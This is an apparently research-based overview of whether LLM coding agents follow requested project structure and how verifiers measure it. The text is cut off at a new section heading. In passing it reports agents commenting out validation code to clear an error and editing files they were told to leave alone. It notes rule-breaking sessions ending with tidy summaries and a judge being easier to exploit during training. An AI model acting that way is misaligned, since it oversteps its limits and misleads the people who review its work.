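# Instruction adherence in LLM code generation: missing project structure and whether feedback loops enforce it

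## What does it mean for a generated project to follow its instructions?

Large language models can write a whole software project from a description in plain English. Most of such a description covers behaviour, or what the program does when it runs. Some descriptions also specify how the code is organised, including which directories must exist, where files go, what both are named, how the code is divided into layers, and which parts may import which. Together these requirements make up the *requested structure*, and each one that a program could check is a *structural constraint*. A model can miss several structural constraints and still produce working software, so people who only run the software may never notice.

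Take this request for a small service that stores bookmarks:

> Build a web service in Python with Flask that saves, lists and deletes bookmarks. Organise the code into the directories `routes/`, `services/`, `repositories/`, `models/` and `tests/`. Include `main.py`, which starts the server, and `requirements.txt`. No file in `routes/` may import from `repositories/`.

Flask is a Python library for web services, and the directories divide the code in a common way. Code in `routes/` receives web requests and sends replies, `services/` holds the application's own rules (such as no duplicate bookmarks), `repositories/` reads and writes the database, and `models/` defines what a bookmark is. Importing means using code from another file, so the last sentence of the request means that the web-facing code must go through `services/` to reach the database. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani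 and Papotti (2026) give language models larger tasks of this kind, with the same four code layers in separate directories, a list of mandatory files and a fixed direction for imports.

A model might plausibly return this:

```
main.py
requirements.txt
test_bookmarks.py
routes/
    bookmarks.py              imports BookmarkRepository
services/
    bookmark_service.py       every method is "pass  # TODO"
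repository/
    bookmark_repository.py    database queries and the Bookmark class
```

The server starts, it saves, lists and deletes a bookmark, and the test file passes. The project still fails to follow the request in six ways.

| Kind of failure | In the bookmark service | Why the program runs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Missing directory | `models/` and `tests/` do not exist | Python needs neither |
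| Misplaced file | `test_bookmarks.py` sits at the top level | The usual test runner finds it there |
| Merged layers | One file holds both the `Bookmark` class and the database queries | Python allows any mixture in a file |
| Stub (a file or function that exists but does nothing useful) | `bookmark_service.py` | No other file calls it |
| Wrong name | `repository/` instead of `repositories/` | Every import uses the same wrong name |
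| Forbidden import | `routes/bookmarks.py` uses the database code directly | Python knows nothing about layers |

These failures mask one another. The stub does no harm only because the routes bypass the service layer through the forbidden import. The wrong name could hide that import from a check that merely searches `routes/` for the word `repositories`.

### Adherence, conformance and working code

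*Adherence* means that the model follows an instruction it received. *Conformance* means that the finished code meets a rule, regardless of who wrote the code or whether they knew the rule. The distinction comes from Gillen's *From prompt rules to failing tests*, which reports experiments on a small layered Python service with nearly the same import rule as the bookmark service.

Adherence and conformance can each occur without the other. If the bookmark request lacked its last sentence, a model might still write routes that only call services, because much published code is written that way. The code would then conform, though the model had no instruction to adhere to. If a colleague's old route already imports from `repositories/` and a model adds a route that correctly goes through `services/`, the model has adhered but the project still does not conform.

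Judging conformance requires only the code and the rule, but judging adherence also requires knowing which instructions the model was given. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) therefore matched each commit (a saved set of changes) by an AI tool to the version of the project's instructions in force at the time.

*Functional correctness*, meaning that the program does the right thing when it runs, is also a separate property. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a large Python web framework. Django's developer documentation requires contributors to test true-or-false values with `assertIs`. A model fixed a real bug and passed the entire test suite, but used `assertTrue`. No test could have caught this, because both functions accept correct code. Across the paper's 500 tasks, models broke 43.1%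 of the project policies that applied, although most of those policies concern documentation, code style and testing rather than layout. Gillen found the same separation with an architecture rule. Sessions that broke the rule passed every functional test and ended with tidy summaries of the work.

A project can also have every required directory and still return the wrong bookmarks. Dente and colleagues test behavior and structure separately. One set of tests, with 291 assertions, sends web requests to the finished server and checks only the replies, so the internal layout cannot affect the score. Other programs inspect the source code for the required layers, database and database library. A task counts as complete only if the project passes both kinds of check.

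Some instructions leave no trace in the finished files. For example, code looks the same whether or not anyone ran a linter (a tool that flags suspect code). Instructions about project structure have this problem much less often. Voria and colleagues found 152 explicit, actionable architecture instructions, and a language model classified 131 of them (86%) as observable in the files, compared with 189 of 767 (about 25%) for instructions on building and running the project. The model tended to call too many instructions observable, so both shares are probably somewhat high, but the gap between them is wide.

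### One long reply or many small steps

Models produce projects in two quite different ways, and structure goes missing at different points in each.

In the older method, the model writes every file in one long reply, each under its path, and a script splits the text into files and saves them. If the reply hits its length limit, the end is cut off, and that may well be the tests. If the model puts two layers under one path, the script saves them as one file. The script creates a directory only when a file belongs in it, so a reply with no file for `models/` produces no `models/` directory. A script that drops the directory part of each path will also save `routes/bookmarks.py` as `bookmarks.py`, so the project can fail to conform even when the reply adhered perfectly. The model never sees the resulting directory tree.

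Sometimes a person, rather than a script, has to put the generated code in the right place. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025) watched programmers use a version of GitHub Copilot that wrote code and described in words where to put it. Some could not work out where a piece belonged.

The newer way uses a *coding agent*, a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps to finish a programming task. The agent runs in a *harness*, the program that gives the model tools, feeds back results and controls when it stops. Dente and colleagues used two harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of Python and lets the model act only through shell commands, so the model might create a file by running a command that writes text to a path. OpenHands adds dedicated tools for editing files, searching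 code and keeping track of tasks. In both harnesses, the agent started from an empty repository (the project's folder and its history) and had a few hundred steps at most.

An agent can list its own directories and find that `models/` is missing, which a model writing one reply cannot do. But it also has more chances to make mistakes. It can run a command from the wrong folder and put a file one level too deep. It can also stop early, which is common enough that Dente and colleagues added a stopping rule to OpenHands to counter it. And it can build the right structure and then break it during a repair. If a program crashes because two files import each other, merging them is a quick fix, but it also merges two layers. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding agents, records a similar shortcut, in which an agent cleared a type error by commenting out the broken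 validation code and leaving TODO placeholders.

### Why people specify structure, and how often

Software depends on some parts of a project's structure. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, relies on a file named `package.json` to describe a project, and one of Eibl and colleagues' participants received a project without it. Imports contain paths, so file and directory names matter once someone else writes code that uses them. The bookmark service runs with `repository/` until a teammate adds a file that imports from `repositories/`, as they would expect from the request. Automatic graders in university courses and benchmarks have to find the file that starts the server before they can test anything.

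Other structure helps the people who work on the code. When web code queries the database directly, Gillen notes, business rules and queries get mixed into the layer that handles requests, and the next person has to separate them. Long before language models, software engineers worried about code slowly diverging from its intended design, which they call architectural erosion. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) applies the term to code written by agents. Human newcomers learn a project's layout from colleagues who review their work, but coding agents often start without that history, so someone has to write the layout down.

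How often people do so in a prompt is not very clear. The most direct evidence is a study by Eibl and colleagues of 16 participants, half graduate students and half professional developers. Each did three tasks, creating or editing a small codebase, which gave 48 prompts. They used either Copilot or GPT-Engineer, a tool that generates whole projects and here ran on the old model gpt-3.5-turbo. According to the abstract, 48% of the prompts included code structure, but the detailed count of prompt contents lists "File/Modular Structure" in only 6 of the 48, about 12%. The two entries that do come to 48% are descriptions of the graphical interface and of how users interact with it. The lower figure looks right, since Eibl and colleagues also remark that most participants did not describe the code or architecture they had in mind.

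The participants rated the results only 2.8 out of 5 on average. Necessary files were missing in 12 of the 48 tasks, and in seven the tool left some or all of the code blank. Yet the researchers counted only three cases in which a tool ignored a requirement the participant had written down. In 20 tasks, the participant left something out of the prompt that they had said aloud minutes earlier. Much of the disappointment was therefore probably due to incomplete prompts rather than failures of adherence. The study is small and its tools are several generations old, so its counts are poor evidence about current agents, but its evidence on what people forget to write down should stay relevant for longer.

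### Instruction files

Developers can state a project's structure in an *instruction file* as well as in a prompt. An instruction file is a plain text file in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of a session for the project's rules. Many agents accept AGENTS.md, which is an open format. CLAUDE.md belongs to Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which since September 2026 also reads AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md. For the bookmark service, the developer could put the list of directories and the import rule in such a file, and each later prompt would need to mention only the new feature.

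In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on GitHub in late November 2026, about 70 times as many as in August 2025. These files are not binding because, as Sharma points out, the model receives them as text alongside the task, the code and command output, and nothing in the agent checks that the code obeys them.

Structure is one of the most common topics in instruction files. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 3,387 of these files from projects where coding agents had already contributed code. Of the AGENTS.md files, 77.5% have a section on repository structure and 60.7% have one on architecture. For CLAUDE.md files, the shares are 68.3% and 58.3%. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) studied a broader population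 of 22,854 popular and active repositories and found that 26.3% have an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level. About 70% of those files cover architecture, close to the share in an earlier sample from *Agent READMEs* by Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), whose categories Zarzycki reused. So people who keep an instruction file mention structure in it far more often than Eibl and colleagues' participants did in their prompts.

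An instruction file can mention structure without requiring it, though. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, noticed that some sections only describe existing conventions and give no explicit instruction. Zarzycki found that 86.2% of projects with instructions include some knowledge about the project, but only 54.3% include a rule on that subject. Voria and colleagues counted only explicit, actionable instructions, and architecture accounted for only the 152 mentioned above, or 1.7% of 8,726. That share is probably too low, because some layout rules may sit in their much larger category of implementation details. Some files do contain firm rules about layout. Zarzycki found that 10.4% of 2,586 files with rules on writing tests prescribe where test files go or how to name them.

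The instructions an agent receives can depend on which file it opens. Many projects keep more than one instruction file. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from these projects and found that 16.1% of the pairs gave guidance that would lead to different behaviour. Some of that divergence is surely deliberate, because half of the 386 pairs covered different parts of the repository.

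All this makes adherence harder to judge than the bookmark request suggests. "No file in `routes/` may import from `repositories/`" is a rule, and an agent that writes such an import has broken it. An instruction file might instead contain "Routes call services, and services call repositories." Most developers would read that as a rule too, but it only describes the code, so a researcher who counts explicit instructions would leave it out.

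## How can a program check whether the requested structure is there?

A *verifier* is a program that inspects a generated project and reports whether a constraint holds. The bookmark request contains eight structural constraints (five directories, two files and one import rule), and a verifier for all of them could fit in about a hundred lines of Python. Each part of the verifier misses something, so it helps to build it one step at a time and run it on the faulty project.

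### A verifier for the bookmark service

The first step compares the project's paths with a *file manifest*, a machine-readable list of the paths that a project must contain:

```
directories:   routes/  services/  repositories/  models/  tests/
files:         main.py  requirements.txt
placement:     test_*.py belongs in tests/
```

For the faulty project, the script reports that `repositories/`, `models/` and `tests/` are missing and that `test_bookmarks.py` is in the wrong place. The last finding depends on interpretation, since the request doesn't specify what goes in `tests/`, but few people would interpret the request differently.

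Checking paths doesn't test what the files contain, so `services/` passes even though its only file does nothing. It also doesn't detect whether an agent changed files it should have left alone. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes an agent that edited core configuration files despite being told not to modify any existing code. The software then failed to start. To detect such edits, a verifier needs a copy of the project from before the session.

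The result also depends on where the script reads the paths. Suppose an agent creates `models/` but never puts a file in it. The directory exists on the agent's disk, but Git, the version-control program that most projects use, ignores empty directories, according to a guide from MIT. The FAQ that Schindelin (2007) discussed on the Git developers' mailing list explained that Git tracks content, and an empty directory has none. The script will therefore find `models/` if it checks the agent's disk, but will report it as missing if it reads a diff (Git's list of changes) or downloads a fresh copy of the project.

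A check that only tests whether a directory exists will pass even if the directory contains nothing but a placeholder file. Developers add these files to make Git keep an empty directory, and often name them `.gitkeep`. *Git: Don't create .gitkeep files, use .gitignore instead* (2023) recommends a short `.gitignore` file instead. The request was to organise code into directories, so a better test is whether each directory contains at least one file with code in it.

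The manifest check reports the same failure for `repository/` as for a missing database layer. An alias table, which lists acceptable variants of each directory name, lets the verifier report "wrong name" instead of "missing". A strict measure of adherence should fail `repository/` because the request gave an exact name, but someone studying whether models separate their layers could reasonably accept it. Either way, the later steps need the name that the project actually uses, or the import check will miss the forbidden import. An alias can also match the wrong directory, since `db/` might hold the repository code or only some scripts that create tables.

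To find stubs, the verifier parses each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code that Python's standard library can produce. It then looks for functions whose body is only `pass`, a text description, or a line that raises a "not implemented" error. This check flags every method in `bookmark_service.py`. It can also flag correct code, because programmers sometimes write a class only to list the methods that other classes must supply, and deliberately leave those methods empty. The check misses functions that always return an empty list. It also misses commented-out validation code with a TODO beside it if the function contains some other statement, because the syntax tree leaves out comments. A text search for `TODO` would find that case, along with many harmless notes.

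The import rule needs the syntax tree too. For every file in `routes/`, the verifier collects the import statements, works out which directory each imported file is in, and reports any that lead to the repository layer. Ready-made tools do this. Import Linter, a tool for Python projects, reads rules from a short configuration file. If the bookmark code sat inside a package called `bookmarks`, the rule would look like this:

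```
[importlinter]
root_package = bookmarks

[importlinter:contract:layers]
name = Routes must not use the database code directly
type = forbidden
source_modules = bookmarks.routes
forbidden_modules = bookmarks.repositories
allow_indirect_imports = True
```

The setting on the last line is easy to forget. Import Linter's *Contract types* explains that it stops indirect imports from counting as a breach. Without it, the tool would reject the requested design, in which routes import services and services import repositories. An import check can also pass because a layer does not exist. In an older version of the same documentation, layers in parentheses are optional, and the tool ignores them if they are absent from the file system. The import check therefore cannot replace the path check.

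Import checks have other gaps. A service file can re-export the repository class, so a route that imports the class from `services/` passes the check while still using the repository directly. A route can also open the database with Python's built-in SQLite library, without importing anything from `repositories/`. When one file contains both the `Bookmark` class and the database queries, there is no import between the two layers to inspect, but requiring at least one class definition in `models/` would catch this.

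Finally, the verifier installs the packages in `requirements.txt`, starts `main.py`, and saves, lists and deletes a bookmark. This step exposes missing packages, syntax errors and circular imports. It finds none of the six structural failures in the example, because the faulty service still runs. This step is best run last and on a copy, since running a Python project creates caches and perhaps a database file, which could interfere with the path check.

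### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier makes a *false accept* when it passes a project that breaks the constraint. It makes a *false reject* when it fails a project that meets the constraint. Small design choices produce both errors. The table compares two verifiers on the same faulty project. The lenient one accepts aliases, tests only whether directories exist, and searches `routes/` for the word `repositories`. The strict one requires exact names and working code, and parses the imports.

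| Constraint | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| `routes/` | pass | pass |
| `services/` | pass | fail (stub) |
| `repositories/` | pass (alias) | fail |
| `models/` | fail | fail |
| `tests/` | fail | fail |
| `main.py` | pass | pass |
| `requirements.txt` | pass | pass |
| No import from routes to repositories | pass | fail |
| Share met | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The lenient verifier's pass for the import rule is clearly a false accept, while its passes for `services/` and `repositories/` are more debatable. A published figure for how often models deliver the requested structure therefore means little unless readers also know the verifier's rules.

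False accepts overstate how well a model follows instructions, and false rejects understate it. If the findings go back to the model, false rejects may also lead it to rewrite correct code. A verifier's developers can test for both errors. They can take a correct project, break one constraint at a time and confirm that the verifier reports each violation. Then they can run it on several correct projects that different people wrote in different styles, where any reported violation is a false reject.

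### Three ways to score a project

The simplest score is the share of constraints met, which is 37.5% for the bookmark service under the strict verifier. An all-or-nothing score gives 1 to a project that meets every constraint and 0 to any other, so the bookmark service gets 0. A third score multiplies compliance by the test results. A project with a perfect layout that fails every test then scores 0, whereas averaging the two would give it 50%. If compliance and tests are both scored all-or-nothing, the product is 1 only when a project meets every constraint and passes every test, and its average over many single attempts estimates *pass@1*, the probability that one attempt does so.

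The all-or-nothing score falls quickly as rules are added. Suppose a prompt sets 20 rules and a model follows each one independently 98% of the time. It follows all 20 in 0.98²⁰ of projects, or about 67%. At 95% per rule, that drops to about 36%. To follow every rule in 90% of projects, the model would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the verifier's mistakes. If each of 20 checks independently rejects 1% of correct projects, about 18% of correct projects will fail.

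*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) reports all three kinds of score for 14 models. Its benchmark has 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each, covering areas such as error handling, security and library choice. Each model got one attempt per task. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what the all-or-nothing score would be if every task had seven constraints and the model broke them independently.

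| Model | Share of constraints met | All constraints met | All met and code correct | All met, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 41.9% | 16.6% | 28% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% | 8% |

The abstract of *CIFE* puts strong models' all-or-nothing scores at 39–66%, which leaves out o3-mini's 84%. These models are old by now, but the gap between the first two columns of figures shows that a model can meet over 90% of constraints and still break at least one constraint in a third of its programs.

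The measured all-or-nothing scores are higher than they would be if failures were independent. Part of the difference probably arises because some tasks have more constraints than others, but failures also seem to cluster. The effect is larger in MultiCodeIF, a benchmark from *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025). On tasks with four constraints, most of them about data structures, GPT-4o met 42.4% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all four about 3% of the time, but it did so 18.8% of the time. Project structure failures plausibly cluster too, because a model that skips the service layer will probably break both the directory constraint and the import rule. The 67% and 36% above are therefore more likely too low than too high.

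### Deterministic checks and model judges

The checks for the bookmark service are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer on the same files. They work well for paths and imports, but they can't easily determine whether a route contains business rules that belong in `services/`, because the syntax tree doesn't mark which lines are business rules. Researchers often use a *model judge* for such questions, a language model that reads the requirement and the code and returns a verdict.

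Benchmarks divide the checks between rules and an LLM judge in quite different ways. MultiCodeIF has 27 types of constraint. It checks 16 by rule and 11 with GPT-4-Turbo. The rule-based checks use Tree-sitter, a parser that handles many programming languages, and cover constraints such as parameter types, naming conventions and required libraries. GPT-4-Turbo assesses algorithms, running time and readability. It also decides whether code uses a required framework such as Flask, though a rule that inspects the imports could probably do this with less computation. None of the 27 types covers directories or imports between layers.

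Gunnu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to judge everything, including whether the program works, without running the code. On a sample of constraint verdicts, the judge agreed with human developers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect), about as well as two developers agreed with each other (0.84). There is no such comparison for its verdicts on whether code works, so the "code correct" column in the table above is less certain than the others.

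Relying on a judge can also change what a benchmark measures, because its designers drop constraints that seem hard to verify. *CIFE* gives a worked example of a Flask service for a product inventory. The final filter removed the example's closest constraint to project structure, a requirement to organise the code into one function per endpoint, on the grounds that some solutions could not be checked for it directly.

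*CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) checks each instruction with its own `verify` function, which either applies a rule or calls Claude Sonnet 4. The 228 instructions came from a study in which 30 developers saw pairs of working solutions and wrote the instruction that would turn the worse one into the better one. When the instruction was part of the original Python prompt, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each followed it 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 41%. GPT-5 reached 90% in the "structural" category, but that category covers choices inside a single file, such as avoiding nested functions or using a dictionary, so the result provides little evidence about directories and layers.

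To test Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Mehralian and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 30 instructions and found four disagreements, or 87% agreement. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. They also had GPT-5 judge some of the Java and JavaScript results instead. Claude Sonnet 4 did not consistently favour its own code, but changing the judge shifted scores by up to seven percentage points, more than the gap between many of the models.

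Fewer studies compare verification by code with verification by a model on the same constraints. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in which a verifier picks which of two responses better follows an instruction. The constraints apply to ordinary text. "Hard" ones concern length, format and keywords, and "soft" ones concern style and content.

| Verifier | Accuracy on hard constraints | Accuracy on soft constraints | Overall |
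|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Model judge (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Model judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Several of these figures are below the 50% that random guessing between two responses would score. Presumably a verifier gets no credit when it gives both responses the same score, as a keyword check will when the responses differ only in style. Even so, the model judges were especially poor at checking keywords and length, which matters here because finding a required keyword is a lot like finding a required path.

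Peng and colleagues also used the verifiers to train a model, rewarding it for responses that passed. Rewards rose faster with only a model judge than with only code, but the model trained with only the judge scored 81.7% on a standard instruction-following test, against 84.5% for one trained with both. The researchers suggest that a model judge may be easier to exploit. The judge, QwQ-32B, also took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs to score a batch of 512 responses, while a path or import check takes a small fraction of a second.

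*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on architecture. Su and colleagues collected 980 architectural decision records, short documents that state a design choice and the reasons for it, from 109 open-source projects. From these they extracted 1,317 decisions that the teams had not rejected or abandoned. For each decision, a small model, Marco-o1, read the record and a few snippets of code, then answered that the code complied, that it did not comply, or that code alone could not settle the question. Three other small models reviewed its answers.

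The four models were right on between 83% and 91% of the 305 decisions that people checked by hand. Marco-o1, the most accurate, recognised every compliant case. It found 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. It did worst on decisions that can't be judged from code, where it was right 69% of the time. Of the 92 cases that models misjudged, 39 concerned deployment and infrastructure, 24 concerned broad principles or intentions, and 16 concerned how modules interact. The reviewers could see the models' answers when they decided what was correct, so these accuracies may be somewhat too high.

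The number of snippets matters more for a rule like the one in the bookmark request. By default, the models received the five snippets most similar to the decision, which may be enough to confirm that a project uses a particular database. But "No file in `routes/` may import from `repositories/`" is a claim about every file in a directory, so five snippets can reveal a breach but not rule one out. A parser can read all the files. Current models are much stronger than the judges in all these studies and can read far more code at once, so their accuracy would surely be higher. Even so, there seems little reason to ask a model whether a directory exists. A sensible division is to check paths, names and imports with code, and to use a judge to assess whether the code in each layer belongs there.

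### Structural failures that ordinary tools miss

Many teams already run type checkers (tools that check whether values are of the right kind), tests and security scanners on every change. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) tested whether these tools catch a problem related to missing structure, where generated code does not fit the rest of the project. For example, the code may import a package that the project never declares, or open a file that does not exist.

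One verifier turns a project into eight graphs, which record imports, function calls, dependencies, data schemas, configuration, files and other resources, the order in which statements can run, and web routes. It then looks for contradictions within and between the graphs. To check configuration in Python, for instance, it finds each place where the code reads an environment variable (a setting from outside the program) in a way that would crash if the variable were absent. It ignores places where the code guards against that, and reports any remaining variables that are missing from the project's configuration files.

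Mothukuri and Parizi gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60 tasks from ten real open-source projects, with varying amounts of context, and collected 336 pieces of generated code. The verifier found 67 structural failures in 42 of them. Type checkers caught two of these failures, and tests, security scanners and simple text patterns caught none, so 65 (97%) went undetected by ordinary tools. The most common failures were missing resources and functions that did not always return what they were supposed to (29 cases together), followed by mismatches between files (18) and undeclared configuration (12).

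The 97% is a share of the failures this verifier found, so it excludes any that the verifier missed. Mothukuri and Parizi confirmed 20 of the 67 individually. For the other 47, they relied on repeated adjustments to the detectors to remove false alarms, and they list an independent audit as future work. The failures also differ from those in the bookmark service, where every import leads to a real file and the layers are wrong only because the request specified different ones. A verifier that checks for internal contradictions would probably pass most of that project. Without access to the request, it can test whether a project is coherent but not whether it has the requested structure.

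Mothukuri and Parizi also ran the verifier on 43 public projects written largely by AI tools and got 1,152 findings in 35 of them, probably including a fair number of false rejects. The largest group, 474 findings, concerns undeclared or non-existent packages. For Python, the detector assumes that a package has the same name in an import as in the public registry. They acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong. For example, code that imports `yaml` needs a package called PyYAML. Another 148 findings concern configuration, mostly settings that the verifier could not find declared anywhere. Developers often keep the file with those settings, `.env`, out of Git because it contains passwords, so a verifier that reads the public copy can report a setting as missing when it is present on the developer's machine.

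## How often is requested structure missing?

Estimates range from almost never to most of the time, depending on the request, the model and the method of counting. In real projects, coding agents followed the average architecture rule in only about 38% of the commits it applied to. Models from 2024 and 2025 given a detailed design left out 4% to 45% of its parts on average, depending on the size of the project and how the models wrote it. The strongest agents of October 2026 can build most small projects from an empty directory, but the tests behind that result barely check how the code is organised.

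### Rules in instruction files

The broadest evidence from real projects comes from Voria and colleagues' November 2026 study of instruction files. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 public repositories, together with 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The median commit changed one file. The instruction files come from a dataset published in 2025, so models more than a year old probably wrote the commits.

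Most of what the files contain was not tested for compliance. To be tested, a statement had to be explicit, call for a concrete action and leave a trace in the code. It then needed a script that could check it and at least one commit to check.

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate statements | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Also call for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leave a trace in the files | 6,552 |
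| Also have an accepted check script | 4,123 |
| Also apply to at least one commit | 2,053 |

Writing thousands of verifiers by hand would have taken too long, so Voria and colleagues used a small code model to write them. For each instruction, the model produced ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and a second script gave the same result on most pairs. They then ran each accepted script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file, which gave 18,594 verdicts.

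One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) tested the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule, which makes compliance look too low. If an instruction file illustrated its naming convention with `test_bookmarks.py`, a script might require a file with exactly that name. Other scripts make compliance look too high, because 62.3% of the accepted scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant. Skipping commits with the wrong file types removes many of these cases, but a script that checks a rule about Python routes would still run on a commit that only changed a Python test.

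On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to.

| Agent | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% | 100% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Codex | 117 | 51.2% | 100% |

Among instructions with five or more applicable commits, Copilot still leads Claude Code, but its lead over Codex is no longer statistically significant. Neither lead is large. In random pairs of one Copilot and one Claude Code instruction, Copilot's would have the higher compliance rate only 15 percentage points more often than the lower one. Voria and colleagues also didn't adjust for differences in the instructions given to each agent, so Copilot's users may have written easier rules.

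### Always or never

Agents followed most instructions either always or never, which the averages don't show. They followed 54.4% of instructions every time the instruction applied to a commit, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. A reviewer who checks a few rules and finds them all followed therefore learns little about the others.

Small samples clearly don't explain this split, although many instructions had few applicable commits. The median instruction applied to three commits, and 540 instructions (26.3%) applied to only one, so their result could only be 0% or 100%. When Voria and colleagues repeated the count for the 1,144 instructions with at least three applicable commits, 87.3% were still at one extreme or the other, as were 86.2% of the 819 with at least five. If agents had followed each instruction 60% of the time, independently for each commit, only about 9% of instructions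 with five commits would have been at an extreme.

Faulty scripts might explain part of the split, though. A script that checks for the wrong file name will fail nearly every commit, and one that passes by default will pass nearly all of them. The scripts also check whole files instead of the lines an agent changed, so an agent that only corrects a spelling mistake fails a rule that the file already broke. They therefore measure whether files conform to the rules more than whether agents follow them. The split is probably real but less extreme than measured.

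High compliance has a similar problem, because nobody ran the same tasks without the instruction file. Agents might have done what some of the always-followed rules required even without being told.

### Architecture and file placement

Agents complied with architecture rules less often than with most other rules. Of the 131 architecture rules that a model had classified as observable, 95 got an accepted script and 40 had an applicable commit. Mean compliance for those 40 was 38.2%, and the median was zero, so at least half of the 40 rules were never followed.

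| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

The architecture average comes from 40 rules, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 53%. The gap between architecture and the other categories is also not statistically significant once Voria and colleagues correct for the large number of comparisons. The architecture average is the most direct figure available on structural rules in real projects, but it is weak evidence.

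The study has no separate category for rules about where files go, so it doesn't show how often those rules were followed. Some probably fall under testing, where compliance was 49.2%, and others under implementation details, where it was 63.6%.

### What goes missing from a supplied design

Most commits in that study made small changes to existing code. A model that starts from nothing must create the whole structure, so it can leave out more. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 61 real Python projects that first appeared after November 2024. For each project, the model received a description of what the software should do and a two-part design. One part listed the packages, what each makes available to the others, and which imports which. The other listed every class with its attributes and methods.

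Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the code without running it, either in one long reply or one file at a time. The completion rate is the share of the design's classes, functions and methods that the model produced. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Size of the original project | Completion, one reply | Completion, file by file | Tests passed, one reply | Tests passed, file by file |
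|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 lines | 65.8% | 95.7% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 500 to 1,000 lines | 69.1% | 83.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 lines | 55.2% | 74.8% | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Over 2,000 lines | 64.3% | 78.4% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

Models that wrote everything in one reply left out between 31% and 45% of the design. Writing file by file cut this to between 4% and 25%. GPT-4o produced 91% of the parts on average when it worked file by file, while DeepSeek-V3 produced only 49% of them on the largest projects. Having the parts didn't mean they worked, since on the smallest projects the models produced far more of the design file by file than in one reply but passed slightly fewer tests.

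Li and colleagues describe several ways parts went missing. In one project, the model left out a function the design called for, `directory_to_markdown`, and wrote three that nobody had requested, including `generate_markdown_structure` and `write_markdown_file`. In another, a navigation class had all the right method names, but the methods contained only `pass`. Elsewhere, code ended up in the wrong layer, or two files imported each other and the program could not start. Li and colleagues suggest that models may read "module" in a design as a physical file, when it means a logical unit with its own responsibilities. They give examples of these failures but no counts, so it isn't clear how common stubs or merged layers were.

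They also scored the overall architecture of each generated project. DeepWiki, a code-reading agent, drew a class diagram of the project, a programmer corrected it, and a second programmer compared it with the original design on a scale from 0 to 4. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged only 2.67. GPT-4o produced most of the parts, so missing parts can't explain all of the low scores. Often the parts were there but the relationships between them were wrong.

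A third way of writing the project, which gave the model its earlier related files before it wrote each new one, made this worse. Models tended to combine old and new code in a single module, which changed the relationships set by the design, even though having the earlier files should have helped them keep the imports consistent.

When Li and colleagues withheld the class-level half of the design, completion in one reply fell to between 31% and 58%. This drop shows how much of the structure a model gets "wrong" when the user hasn't written it down. It is weak evidence about adherence, since the models could hardly produce classes whose names they had never seen.

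These models are all old now. The completion rate covers classes and functions but not directories, so a project could score 100% with every class in the wrong folder.

### Building a library from one document

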